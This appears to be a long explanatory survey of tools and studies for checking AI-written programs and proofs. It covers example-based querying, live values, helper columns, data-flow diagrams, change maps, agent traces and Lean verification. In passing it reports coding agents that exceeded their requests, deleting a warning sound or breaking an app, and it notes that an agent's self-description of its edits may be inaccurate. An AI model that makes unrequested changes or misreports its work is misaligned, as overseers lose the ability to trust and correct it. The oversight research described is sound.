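questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With one bit per answer, a candidate that starts at one in a thousand needs no more than nine. But the method may stop at the wrong candidate, if that candidate started out as more probable and happens to fit every answer.

### What the non-programmers got right

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who weren't studying computer science and had never used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial, then answered questions about 240 requests from Spider. On average, 2.5 students examined each request, and each of them answered 1.84 questions about it. APEL pooled their answers, giving less weight to students who often disagreed with the others and with Codex.

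The table shows how often each method arrived at the right program at each of Spider's difficulty levels. The last column shows how often the right program was among the candidates.

| Difficulty | Codex's top candidate | Students using APEL | Spider's experts | Right program on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
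| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students gained 16 of a possible 29 points, since no annotator could have raised the overall result above 88%. They helped most with the hard requests, where Codex's first choice was often wrong but the right program was nearly always on the list.

The match with the experts is less impressive than it sounds. Two of the researchers set the standard by answering APEL's questions themselves and correcting Spider's program for the 61 of 240 requests where their answer was clearly better. Any error in Spider's programs that APEL's questions didn't expose stayed in the standard. The experts had also written their programs without a list of candidates, and Spider had favoured short, plausible programs to make the data easier to learn from. The improvement over Codex is better evidence because both figures use the same candidates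 and the same standard.

The experts' mistakes show that small examples can reveal errors that are easy to miss in SQL. One of the experts' programs was supposed to find the youngest person, but it returned a single name even if two people tied for youngest. Another was supposed to count the concerts by each singer, but it left out singers who had given none. Both errors are easy to see in a table with three rows.

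The databases in the student study contained about eight records on average. In a separate test with simulated annotators who always answered correctly, the databases for each request contained about 10 records in total, compared with an average of 33,295 in Spider's own sample databases. APEL reached 91% accuracy with the small databases and 86% with Spider's, so a few small databases were at least as informative as one too large to check by eye. Part of the advantage came from asking several questions, because a single small database gave only 81%.

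### Where the students went wrong

The students chose the right output only 72% of the time. Some questions required heavy arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456, or averaging eight nine-digit numbers. APEL measures the difficulty of a database by its number of records, so it treats eight long numbers as no harder than eight short ones.

Some databases also broke rules that people take for granted. For example, listing people by age should always give the same result whether a program sorts by birthday or by recorded age. APEL found a database where the results differed because the ages and birthdays contradicted each other. That database does distinguish the two programs, but it would never occur in practice, and it confused people.

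Other requests were ambiguous. One asked how many friends Kyle has, but the database contained two students called Kyle. Another asked for properties that are "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", which leaves it unclear whether a one-room house counts. Some of the students who did this work spent a lot of time trying to guess what a request meant, and some found the work so boring that they wouldn't want to do it again.

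Pooling students' answers made up for some of these mistakes. When the researchers used only one randomly chosen student's answers for each request and eliminated every candidate that contradicted them, accuracy fell from 75% to 67%. Someone checking a program for their own use has nobody to pool answers with, so 67% is probably the fairer comparison, although that person would know what their own request meant, including which Kyle it referred to.

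### Confirming an answer or supplying one

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) studies a related system called TiCoder. The user describes a function, and a model writes several versions of it along with some *tests*, each with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder shows the user the test that splits the versions most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It then removes the versions that fail if the user accepts the test, or the versions that pass if the user rejects it.

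Fifteen people took part, all of them programmers, so the results are weak evidence about non-experts. They had to find the correct function among five suggestions, at most one of which was right. On average, they succeeded 40% of the time when they saw all five straight away, and 84% when they first accepted or rejected two tests. When they had to supply the correct outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, not significantly better than 40%. Removing one or two suggestions makes a lucky guess more likely, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from 40% to 84%.

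In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 in the test accepted it. Half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3, the first gap inside the list.

People find it easier to recognize the right answer than to produce it, but they may also accept whatever answer the test gives. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the test had given 3, some people might not have noticed the mistake. APEL's format should reduce this risk, because it would show 0 and 3 side by side without recommending either.

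TiCoder also tolerates users' mistakes less well than APEL. If the user judges a test wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct version, and the user can only choose a faulty one or reject them all. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip questions they're unsure about.

An accepted test remains useful because a computer can rerun it whenever an AI agent changes the program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats such tests as the simplest kind of *specification*, a statement of what a program must do that is precise enough for a computer to check the program against it. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that appeared twice. Choosing one settles this ambiguity, but not what should happen to an empty list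 or whether "Anna" and "anna" are duplicates.

### Asking about a rule instead of an example

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, tried to get more out of each answer by asking about general behaviour. A person using their tool, Socrates, might choose what the program should return when a table contains several rows for the same user: one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record. The answer applies to every table of this kind.

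Methods that use concrete examples can only compare programs on the inputs they have. In tests with simulated users who made no mistakes, older methods of this type returned a wrong program in about a quarter of the tasks involving tables and similar data, because the remaining candidates agreed on every available input but differed on others. Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks, though the researchers had made sure the candidates always included it.

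Barnaby and colleagues also ran a study with 18 computer science students, who answered 88.5% of Socrates' questions correctly, against 64.1% when they had to give the correct output for a concrete input. The gap was widest for tasks with photographs, where people overlooked or misidentified objects. But in the second task the students had to produce the outputs themselves, which TiCoder's users also found harder than judging them. They didn't test APEL's format, in which people choose from outputs the programs have already produced.

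Questions about rules can also be mistranslated. Socrates writes its questions in formal logic and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translate them into English, but nothing checks the translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the logical statements are simple. But if a translation were wrong, the user would see a sensible question, answer it correctly and get the wrong program. APEL avoids this risk by showing the data and the programs' actual outputs, which don't need translating.

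### When the right program isn't on the list

In APEL's student study, the right program was missing from the list for 12% of the requests. One Spider request is for the recording company that was founded earliest, but the database gives only the years in which orchestras were founded, so the correct response is that it can't answer the question. Spider's program returns the recording company of the oldest orchestra, which looks plausible but is wrong. An annotator reported the problem in a comment box, but APEL didn't use the comments. It always returns its most probable candidate, even if all the candidates are wrong.

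Better models will put the right program on the list more often, but their probabilities may still be misleading. Chan and Cotterell had six small open models infer 1,114 Python functions from examples alone, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Choosing inputs by information gain improved the accuracy of five of the models, but the best result was only 41.5%. Depending on the model and the setting, 34% to 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, and in 13% to 49% none of the sampled programs fitted the examples. Even a user who always answers correctly can't make up for a bad list of candidates. All six models were also overconfident, since the behaviour they produced most often was right much less often than its share of the samples suggested. The task is harder than APEL's because the models had no description of what the function should do, and much stronger models now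 exist.

### When every candidate has the same flaw

If every candidate leaves out singers without concerts, they all return the same list. APEL then finds no disagreement to ask about, so the error goes undetected. This is likely when the flaw comes from a consistent tendency of the model. Such errors may make up a larger share of the remaining failures as models improve and their candidates agree more often.

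When a model makes a mistake only some of the time, disagreement between its programs can reveal flaws that the user would never have looked for. For instance, the agents that rebuilt features for Deng and colleagues reintroduced the vulnerability in only some runs. So among several versions of the physiotherapist's app, some might have the database rule and others might not. A computer could find this difference without anyone thinking of the test in advance. It could request all the notes as Ben in each version, get two notes from some and five from others, and ask the physiotherapist which is right.

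This is speculative, because Zhong and colleagues tried APEL only on database queries and, with simulated annotators, on text-matching patterns. Neither is much like an app. The search would also have to include requests that bypass the app's own pages.

### When no small example reveals the difference

Suppose that one program lists all of a shop's customers and another stops after the first 100. The two agree on every database with 100 customers or fewer, so APEL, with its limit of 30 records, can never tell them apart. Raising the limit would let it find the difference, but the annotator would then have to check a list of 101 names. (A question about the rule would work well here: should the list stop at 100?)

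The search also takes time. APEL needed up to several minutes to find one database, so Zhong and colleagues prepared all of them before the study. This took about 100 hours of processor time for 240 requests. Lahiri notes that the resources needed to sample many versions become a problem for large pieces of code. For an app, a search has to choose whole sequences of actions, because an app has many features whose effects depend on what happened before, whereas a database query has one input and one output.

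### When people don't know what they want

All these methods assume that the person knows the right answer, but often the person has never thought about it. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) found that even supposedly clear requests in the Spider benchmark allow several reasonable programs. One request asks for all sculptures that are not in gallery 226, but doesn't specify whether to include sculptures with no recorded location. A simple SQL program leaves them out, because SQL treats a missing location as unknown. Someone planning an exhibition might want them left out, while someone looking for lost sculptures would want exactly those entries.

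Asking people about an input on which candidate programs disagree can help them decide, provided that they see the consequences and can say that they don't know, but it also takes up their time. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for asking people to confirm inputs one at a time and carrying nothing over to the next task, which leaves them with more decisions to make. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that tries to ask only questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses earlier answers to decide which questions are still open. The method improved the choice of questions for four coding agents, but its effect on developers' workload is still untested.

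## Pictures of a program's values, steps and structure

APEL and TiCoder show a person a program's inputs and outputs. Between input and output, the program counts things, joins tables and discards rows, and a flaw that nobody would recognize in the final answer can be obvious in one of these intermediate results. *Software visualization*, a branch of computer science, turns these intermediate results into pictures. It also maps how a program's parts fit together, which can show what an AI agent has just changed.

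### Live values beside each line

In *live programming*, the editor shows a program's values next to its code and updates them whenever the code changes. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps people judge AI-written code. They built LEAP, a Python editor in which an AI assistant suggests five versions of a function. When a user previews a version, LEAP runs it on a test input and shows the values each line produces in small boxes beside the code.

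The 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers, all of whom used Python at least occasionally. Eight had the live values. The other nine used the same editor without them, but could run the code and add commands to print particular values. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks. The researchers had chosen the five suggestions for each task in advance.

One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a strand of DNA, taking the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. To use a made-up strand, AGTAGT contains both AG and GT twice, so the answer should be AG. A program that keeps the last of the tied pairs returns GT instead:

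| Step in the faulty program | Value on screen |
|---|---|
| Split the strand into pairs | AG, GT, TA, AG, GT |
| Count each pair | AG: 2, GT: 2, TA: 1 |
| Return the most common pair | GT |

Somebody who sees only the result would have to count the pairs by hand to know that GT is wrong. The second row shows the tie, so anyone who remembers the rule about ties can see that the program broke it.

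Five of the eight people with live values found the flaw by noticing the equal counts, and the other three found it by reading the code or trying their own inputs. Three of the nine people without live values accepted a faulty suggestion. One of them never ran the code, and the other two ran a single suggestion and overlooked the tie. One person had relied partly on a comment that wrongly described the code as settling ties alphabetically.

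The other task involved statistics about dogs, with some data missing, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. All six failures in the study, three on each task, were therefore in the group without live values, but the difference was not significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). If live values made no difference, all three failures on a task would still be in the same group about 21% of the time.

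Counting people instead of tasks gives a stronger result, which Ferdowsi and colleagues don't report. The six failures came from five people, and a split of five out of nine against none out of eight would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But this after-the-fact calculation treats running out of time as equivalent to accepting a wrong program. The study is encouraging, but too small to settle much. Earlier experiments with live programming, on human-written code, also gave mixed results. Some found that programmers caught more bugs, and others found no effect on how efficiently they understood the code.

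The live values did change how people worked. On the dog task, people who had them kept the list of suggestions in focus for a median of 14% of the time, compared with 30% for people without them, so they probably read less. They also found that task less demanding and much less frustrating. They found the DNA task no easier, perhaps because more of them had discovered that the code was wrong and were trying to fix it.

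LEAP shows values only for the test input, and the tie was visible because the researchers had supplied a strand that contained one. On the strand AGTAG, the faulty program correctly returns AG and every box looks fine. Live values therefore work best with an input that exposes the flaw, which a search like APEL's could find. They are also awkward for non-experts because they sit beside lines of code. The counts are easy to understand once a reader has found them and knows that they are counts.

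### Spreadsheets that show their working

ColDeco, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, shows a program's values without its code. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (*COLDECO*, 2023) designed it for people who ask an AI model to fill in a new spreadsheet column and never see the program that does it.

Their example is a request for a column of people's initials. The AI writes a program that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The first few rows look right, but two people further down have no middle name, and the program leaves their initials blank.

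ColDeco can split the calculation into *helper columns*, each showing one intermediate result. The program first joins two letters and then adds a third, so the first split gives a column for each part. Two of the example's 11 rows then look like this:

| First name | Middle name | Last name | First two letters | Last letter | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher | Michael | Fleming | CM | F | CMF |
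| William | | Smith | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

The user can find the error without reading code. The last letter is right in both rows, so the problem must be in the first two. Splitting that column again shows that the program found the W of William but failed on the missing middle name.

ColDeco uses *summary rows* to help people find those two rows in a long spreadsheet. It gives every value a rough label, such as missing, blank, true or positive, and groups rows whose labels match in every column. It then shows one row from each group and the group's size. The 11 people fall into a group of nine with complete names and a group of two without middle names, so the blank result appears near the top of the display however long the spreadsheet is.

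The labels are crude, though. If a program rounds a price to 14 instead of 15, both numbers are positive, so the faulty row can end up in the same group as correct ones, and ColDeco may well show a correct row as the group's example. One task in the user study involved rounding prices.

Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 spreadsheet users to judge four AI-written columns, two of them correct and two with errors in a small set of rows. Participants had seven minutes per task. Every task included summary rows and a plain-language description, and each person also had helper columns for two of the four. Participants correctly diagnosed the correct columns in 43 of 48 attempts, but the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. In the other 28 attempts at faulty columns, they answered wrongly 12 times and ran out of time 16 times.

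Helper columns did not improve these results. One task was to mark a television show "Yes" if it had a popularity of at least 1,000, or an average rating of at least 8.0 from at least 10,000 votes. With helper columns, two people diagnosed the faulty program correctly, six were wrong and four ran out of time. Without them, seven were correct, three were wrong and two ran out of time. The difference in wrong answers wasn't significant, and the researchers suspect that the interaction was too complicated. The program was a chain of conditions with its error in the last one. People had to split the column four times to reach it, and each split added more columns to the screen.

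The participants nevertheless gave helper columns an average of 4.5 out of 5 for showing intermediate values, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Such ratings may explain why *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites helper columns as improving people's ability to diagnose errors, but ColDeco's own figures don't show such an improvement. The study also didn't compare ColDeco with an ordinary spreadsheet, since every participant had at least two of its features. The researchers thought it would trivially beat having no tools, which is plausible but uncertain given what happened with the television shows.

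### A diagram of the steps, and the steps that are missing

A longer analysis may load several tables, combine them, remove some rows and calculate averages. *WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) draws such an analysis as a flow diagram that grows while an AI model writes the code.

An ordinary program draws the picture. It parses the code and picks out operations it recognizes, such as filtering, sorting, grouping and merging. It also adds commands that record the size of each table before and after each operation, and runs the code one piece at a time. The viewer sees a box for each table, operation and result, with small pictures of tables moving along the lines between them. If a table loses rows, its picture shrinks. Clicking on a box opens the actual data, and changing a setting in the box changes the code.

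In the researchers' example, a lecturer asks an AI to compare the marks of students from different backgrounds. The AI merges a table of students with a table of marks but matches them on the wrong column, so some rows disappear. If 120 students go into the merge and 97 come out, the lecturer can ask what happened to the other 23 without knowing how to code.

Twelve postgraduates, most of them fairly familiar with data analysis and with the Python library involved, judged ten AI-written analyses. They had the diagram for half of them. For the other half they had the same interface with only the code, which contained comments explaining each step. Four of the analyses were sound and six contained an error. Xie and colleagues report a success rate for each analysis, and adding these up by type of error gives a more informative picture than the overall average:

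| Analysis | Correct judgments with the diagram | Correct judgments with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (four analyses) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| An operation done wrongly (two) | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| An operation missing (four) | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The catch rate rose from 58% to 67%, with hardly any false alarms in either condition. That is only three more catches out of 36, which could easily be due to chance. The whole gain came from one analysis, in which the AI had sorted numbers as if they were text. Text sorting compares the first characters first, so in descending order 95,000 comes above 120,000, an error that is easy to see in the sorted table. Five of the six people with the diagram caught it, compared with two of the six who had only the code. The researchers attribute this difference to how easy the table was to open with the diagram.

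The diagram made no difference overall when the code left something out. This makes sense because each box stands for an operation in the code, so a missing operation has no box and the viewer has to think of it unprompted. One request was for the ten employees with the highest current salaries, and the AI failed to exclude people on leave. Four of six people caught this with the diagram and five of six without it.

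A table can show the same omission, provided that it includes the right column. Suppose the request is for the three best-paid people currently at work:

| Employee | Salary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Osei | 91,000 | Working |
| Lind | 88,000 | On leave |
| Rao | 85,000 | Working |

Anyone who knows the request can see that Lind shouldn't be on the list. Without the last column, the list looks fine.

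Hiding the columns a program doesn't use makes a display easier to read, but it can also hide the program's mistakes. ColDeco's summary rows, for instance, include only the columns that take part in the calculation. If a program should check whether somebody is on leave but doesn't, this rule would hide the status column, which is the one that reveals the flaw. The viewer could still find it in the full spreadsheet, but would have to know to look. It would be safer to choose columns based on the request as well as the code.

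A tool can also put the program's assumptions into words. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* describes two systems that do this. One breaks an analysis into small steps, each with assumptions that the user can edit. The other presents the assumptions, the plan and the code in three stages. In an experiment with 18 people, users reported significantly more control than with an ordinary chat. An assumption such as "include everyone on the payroll" would make a missing filter visible, so the user could object to it. However, users who feel more in control may not catch more errors. In the WaitGPT study, ten of the 12 participants felt more confident that the analysis was correct when they had the diagram, although participants caught hardly any more errors with it.

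A diagram can also fail to show errors in the operations it includes. If the AI writes its own small function to transform the data, WaitGPT labels the step "lambda function", Python's name for a short unnamed function, but doesn't show what the function does. One participant asked what would happen if the AI made a mistake in a setting that the diagram didn't include, in which case the diagram would still look correct.

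### Maps of what an agent changed

Pictures of values and data operations are manageable for an analysis of 20 or 50 lines, but an app may have thousands. Its owner often also wants to know, after each request, whether the agent changed only what it was supposed to.

A map can help show a program's structure. Programmers divide software into *modules*, parts that each do a particular job, such as logging people in or sending email. A module *depends* on any other module it uses. The map has a box for each module and an arrow for each dependency or flow of data.

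*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares two such maps, one from before an agent's edit and one from after it. The developer first gives the coding agent a set of rules for describing the program. After an edit, the agent writes a file that lists the program's parts and connections at several levels of detail, from the whole system down to individual components. Rasoi draws the new map from this file and marks in colour what the agent added, modified or removed. The developer then decides whether the change stayed within the request.

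Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, and some found things they hadn't expected. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The summary of changes included a "-1", meaning that a part had been removed, though the developer hadn't asked for any removals. The agent had deleted a short sound that warned users. Here the map had an advantage over running the app, which would have exposed the deletion only if the developer had triggered a warning and noticed the silence.

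Another developer asked the agent to divide a large web app into cleaner modules. The new map had no new boxes at any level, which was suspicious even before anyone ran the code. Running it confirmed that the change had broken the app. A third developer didn't understand why a machine-learning model seemed to train properly but hardly improved on its tests. The map showed that the agent had not updated the scripts that loaded and evaluated the model.

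These are good examples of catches, but the study had no comparison group and no set of known flaws to find, so we can't tell what share of unwanted changes the developers caught, or how many they would have found from a list of changed files. Their answers to the final questionnaire are more reassuring than those in the WaitGPT study. Ten of the 12 felt more confident in their own understanding of the program, while only two trusted the coding agent more, which is probably the combination an oversight tool should aim for.

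Rasoi's greatest weakness is that the agent under inspection describes its own work. Rasoi calculates the difference between the two maps itself, so a deleted module can show up even when the agent's written summary doesn't mention it. But this works only if the agent describes the new version accurately. If the agent leaves out a module it mistakenly added, or lists one that no longer works, Rasoi has no independent record to check the description against. WaitGPT avoids this problem by working from the code, but it covers only the operations its parser recognizes.

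Sahni and colleagues also limit their maps to the main modules and explicit relationships, because a map of everything in a large program would be unreadable. A map of the physiotherapist's app from earlier might show a box for the web page, a box for the database and an arrow between them. The arrow would look the same whether or not the database had the rule that stops Ben from reading Ana's notes.

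### A drawing of the agent's work

An agent's *execution trace* is the record of the files it read, the commands it ran, the edits it made and the errors it met during a task. Coding tools normally show the trace as a long text log. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws the trace as a branching diagram. Icons show the kind of action, larger circles mark actions that took longer, and failed actions are red. Users can click on a step to see its details, or go back to it and send the agent in a different direction without losing the work done before that step. *AdaLens* (2026) similarly draws agents' long data analyses as a storyline.

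To test the drawings, Yan and colleagues collected ten traces from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered five questions using VibeTrace's diagram and five using the ordinary log.

| | VibeTrace | Text log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
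| Average time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. This is by far the clearest advantage any of these pictures has shown in work with AI, and the picture also cut the time taken by more than half. But the participants answered questions about the agent's activity and didn't have to judge whether the finished program was right. An agent can build the wrong program even if it completes every step without an error.

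Two cases from a separate study with eight expert users show the difference. In one, an agent compared two ways of building a chat interface and was supposed to present the results as a web page. The diagram contained three red steps. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, which did no lasting harm. The other two were red because the agent lacked the tool for writing files. It had tried to save its notes through one enormous command, and had then called the missing tool anyway. The user clicked through the red steps and learned the cause from the agent's summary at the end.

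In the other case, an agent built an app that suggests meals, and the user disliked its colours and visual style. No step had failed, so the diagram showed nothing in red, and the user found the problem by looking at the app. The diagram still made the problem easier to fix, because the user used it to return to the point just before the agent began building and then asked the agent to settle the design first.

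Security flaws are probably like the meal app in this respect, because a trace marks an insecure edit the same way as any other successful edit.

### The older record

Researchers were making pictures of programs long before AI wrote code, and they learned not to trust a picture just because people like it. *Algorithm visualizations* are animations that show students, for example, how a sorting method puts numbers in order. In *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness*, Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) tried to explain why these animations had not caught on in mainstream computer science teaching despite their appeal. Experiments had given mixed results. The researchers mainly found that what students do with a visualization matters more than what it shows them.

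A later review, *Algorithm Visualization*, describes the same gap between popularity and results. Almost all teachers view the animations favourably, and students consistently say they like them. Some experiments found that the animations improved understanding, but others found no significant difference.

The lesson applies fairly directly to people who oversee AI. A person who watches WaitGPT's diagram grow is much like a student watching an animation. Someone who must state how many rows should remain after a merge before seeing the answer engages more actively with the picture and may be more likely to notice when the number is wrong, though none of the studies above tested this.

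Maps of program structure have a somewhat better record. CodeCity draws a program as a three-dimensional city, with buildings for units of code and districts for the packages that contain them. In *Software Systems as Cities*, Wettel, Lanza and Robbes (2011) noted that researchers had evaluated few software visualizations empirically. They tested CodeCity with 41 people from universities and industry, at four locations in three countries. Those who used it solved program-comprehension tasks significantly more accurately and quickly than those who used conventional tools. In *CodeCity*, Moreno-Lumbreras, Minelli and colleagues (2021) later compared virtual reality with an ordinary screen in a study of 24 people. People were much faster in virtual reality and about as accurate.

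So a picture of a program's structure can help people who understand software answer questions about it. This somewhat supports Rasoi's approach, but the CodeCity tasks were about how a program was organized, and an owner usually cares first about whether the program does the right thing.

Few of these tools became available to ordinary users. In *Towards Actionable Visualization*, Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026) revisit their survey of 86 studies of software visualization designs. The tools had lasted 3.7 years on average, and only 26% had publicly available code. Graduate students built many of them and had little reason to maintain them once the paper was out.

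Merino and colleagues argue that AI removes the main obstacle to building a picture for one passing question, which was the effort it took. Judging the picture has not become any easier, and a generated chart can misrepresent its data just as a generated sentence can. They recommend simple drawings in which every mark corresponds to something measurable and the viewer can always reach the underlying data. They did not test this in an experiment, but the WaitGPT results fit it quite well, since the one error that people caught much more often was one they could see by opening the table.

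### What the viewer has to know

Almost everyone in the recent studies could program or had worked with coding agents. ColDeco comes closest to testing non-experts, but 18 of its 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers. Sahni and colleagues chose experienced developers deliberately, because Rasoi relies on people being able to reason about software architecture. The measured benefits therefore can't simply be transferred to the teacher or the physiotherapist. What can be compared is how much knowledge each picture requires:

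| Picture | What the viewer has to know | A flaw it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Table of intermediate results | What the data mean and what the task requires | A person on leave in a list of current staff |
| Number of rows after each step | Whether that step should lose any rows | Students who disappear in a merge |
| Live values beside code | The task, and roughly what each line is for | A tie settled in favour of the wrong pair |
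| Diagram of data operations | What filtering, grouping and merging do | Grouping by the wrong column |
| Map of modules | What each part does and which parts a request should affect | A deleted warning sound |
| Trace of an agent's actions | What the agent's tools do and which errors matter | An agent that can't save its files |

The first two pictures suit a non-expert best because the viewer can check them against what they know about the task. A payroll clerk knows who is on leave, but still needs a table that is short enough to read and includes the relevant columns. ColDeco's results also suggest that the tool should show the useful intermediate table directly, since its users struggled when they had to go through several layers to find it.

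The next two can be adapted. The count of letter pairs doesn't need the code beside it, so a renderer could show the strand, the counts and the result, each with a plain label. A diagram of data operations could replace "filter" with the number of people removed and a few of their names. An AI model could write these labels, but they could be wrong too, so it would be safer for ordinary software to supply the numbers and names.

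Module maps and traces are harder to adapt because they describe how somebody built the program. A trace may contain dozens of failed commands that the agent recovered from, and a person who doesn't know what the commands do can't tell a harmless failure from a serious one. Using a map to spot unexpected changes requires less expertise. If the physiotherapist asks for appointment reminders and the map marks "treatment notes" as modified, the physiotherapist can't tell whether the change is bad but can reasonably ask why adding reminders affected the notes.

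One of Rasoi's users had a similar reaction to a module that should not have changed and planned, if an error appeared, to ask the agent why it had added it. A developer can check the agent's answer against the code, but the physiotherapist can only decide whether it sounds convincing or ask for another demonstration, such as a table of the notes before and after the change.

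## Machine-checked proofs and the statement people still have to read

A mathematical proof cannot be run, and a picture of its steps is usually no easier to judge. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a person has to judge only the *formal statement*, the theorem written in that language. This is an extreme kind of rendering because it can reduce millions of lines of proof to one verdict and a few lines of logic.

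People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which nobody is going to read.

### How a proof becomes a yes or no

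At the centre of Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, is a small program called the *kernel*, which checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Take the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 with an operation S that gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof applies them one at a time:

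2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

To check this, the kernel only has to compare symbols.

Logical steps work in much the same way. In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If somebody applies this function to a proof of R instead, the kernel compares R with P and rejects the step because they differ, no matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

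Translating a proof into Lean can expose errors that other reviews miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days translating an algebra paper into Lean. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several independent AI reviews had not found. The model then repaired both.

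### What a yes leaves open

If Lean's kernel is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false, then any statement whose proof it accepts follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. The kernel's acceptance also leaves open whether the definitions are right and which axioms the proof uses.

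An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a dishonest author could "prove" a famous conjecture in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking an object of some kind whenever at least one exists |
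| `Quot.sound` | Treating related objects as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4 |

The same list reveals any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Lean's underlying logic is not a serious worry for most mathematicians. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) considered a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They proved that Lean can establish exactly the ones that can be proved in standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets.

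Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a theorem can look right and mean something else. The Lean manual therefore treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called Comparator. Somebody writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, runs it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file. A person then has to read only that file and the definitions it relies on.

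### Seventeen million lines and one definition

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came without a paper. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

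The definition of the hypothesis takes up one line. Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and its parts translate as follows:

| In Lean | In English |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
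| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half. |

Even this line takes some knowledge to read. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so the definition excludes that point. `1 / 2` means one half only because `s.re` is a real number. When Lean divides natural numbers, it rounds down, so `1 / 2` would be 0.

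The reader also has to know what `riemannZeta` means. If somebody had defined it as a function that always returns 5, it would never be zero and the theorem would be trivial. Here the definition came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which has more than 700 contributors. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the theory of these functions for Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a classical theorem about primes. The statement of the hypothesis existed at least 20 months before its proof, so nobody could have altered it to suit the proof. Being able to prove the classical theorem from the definitions is also good evidence that they are correct.

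The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct, on these grounds:

| Question | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
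| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

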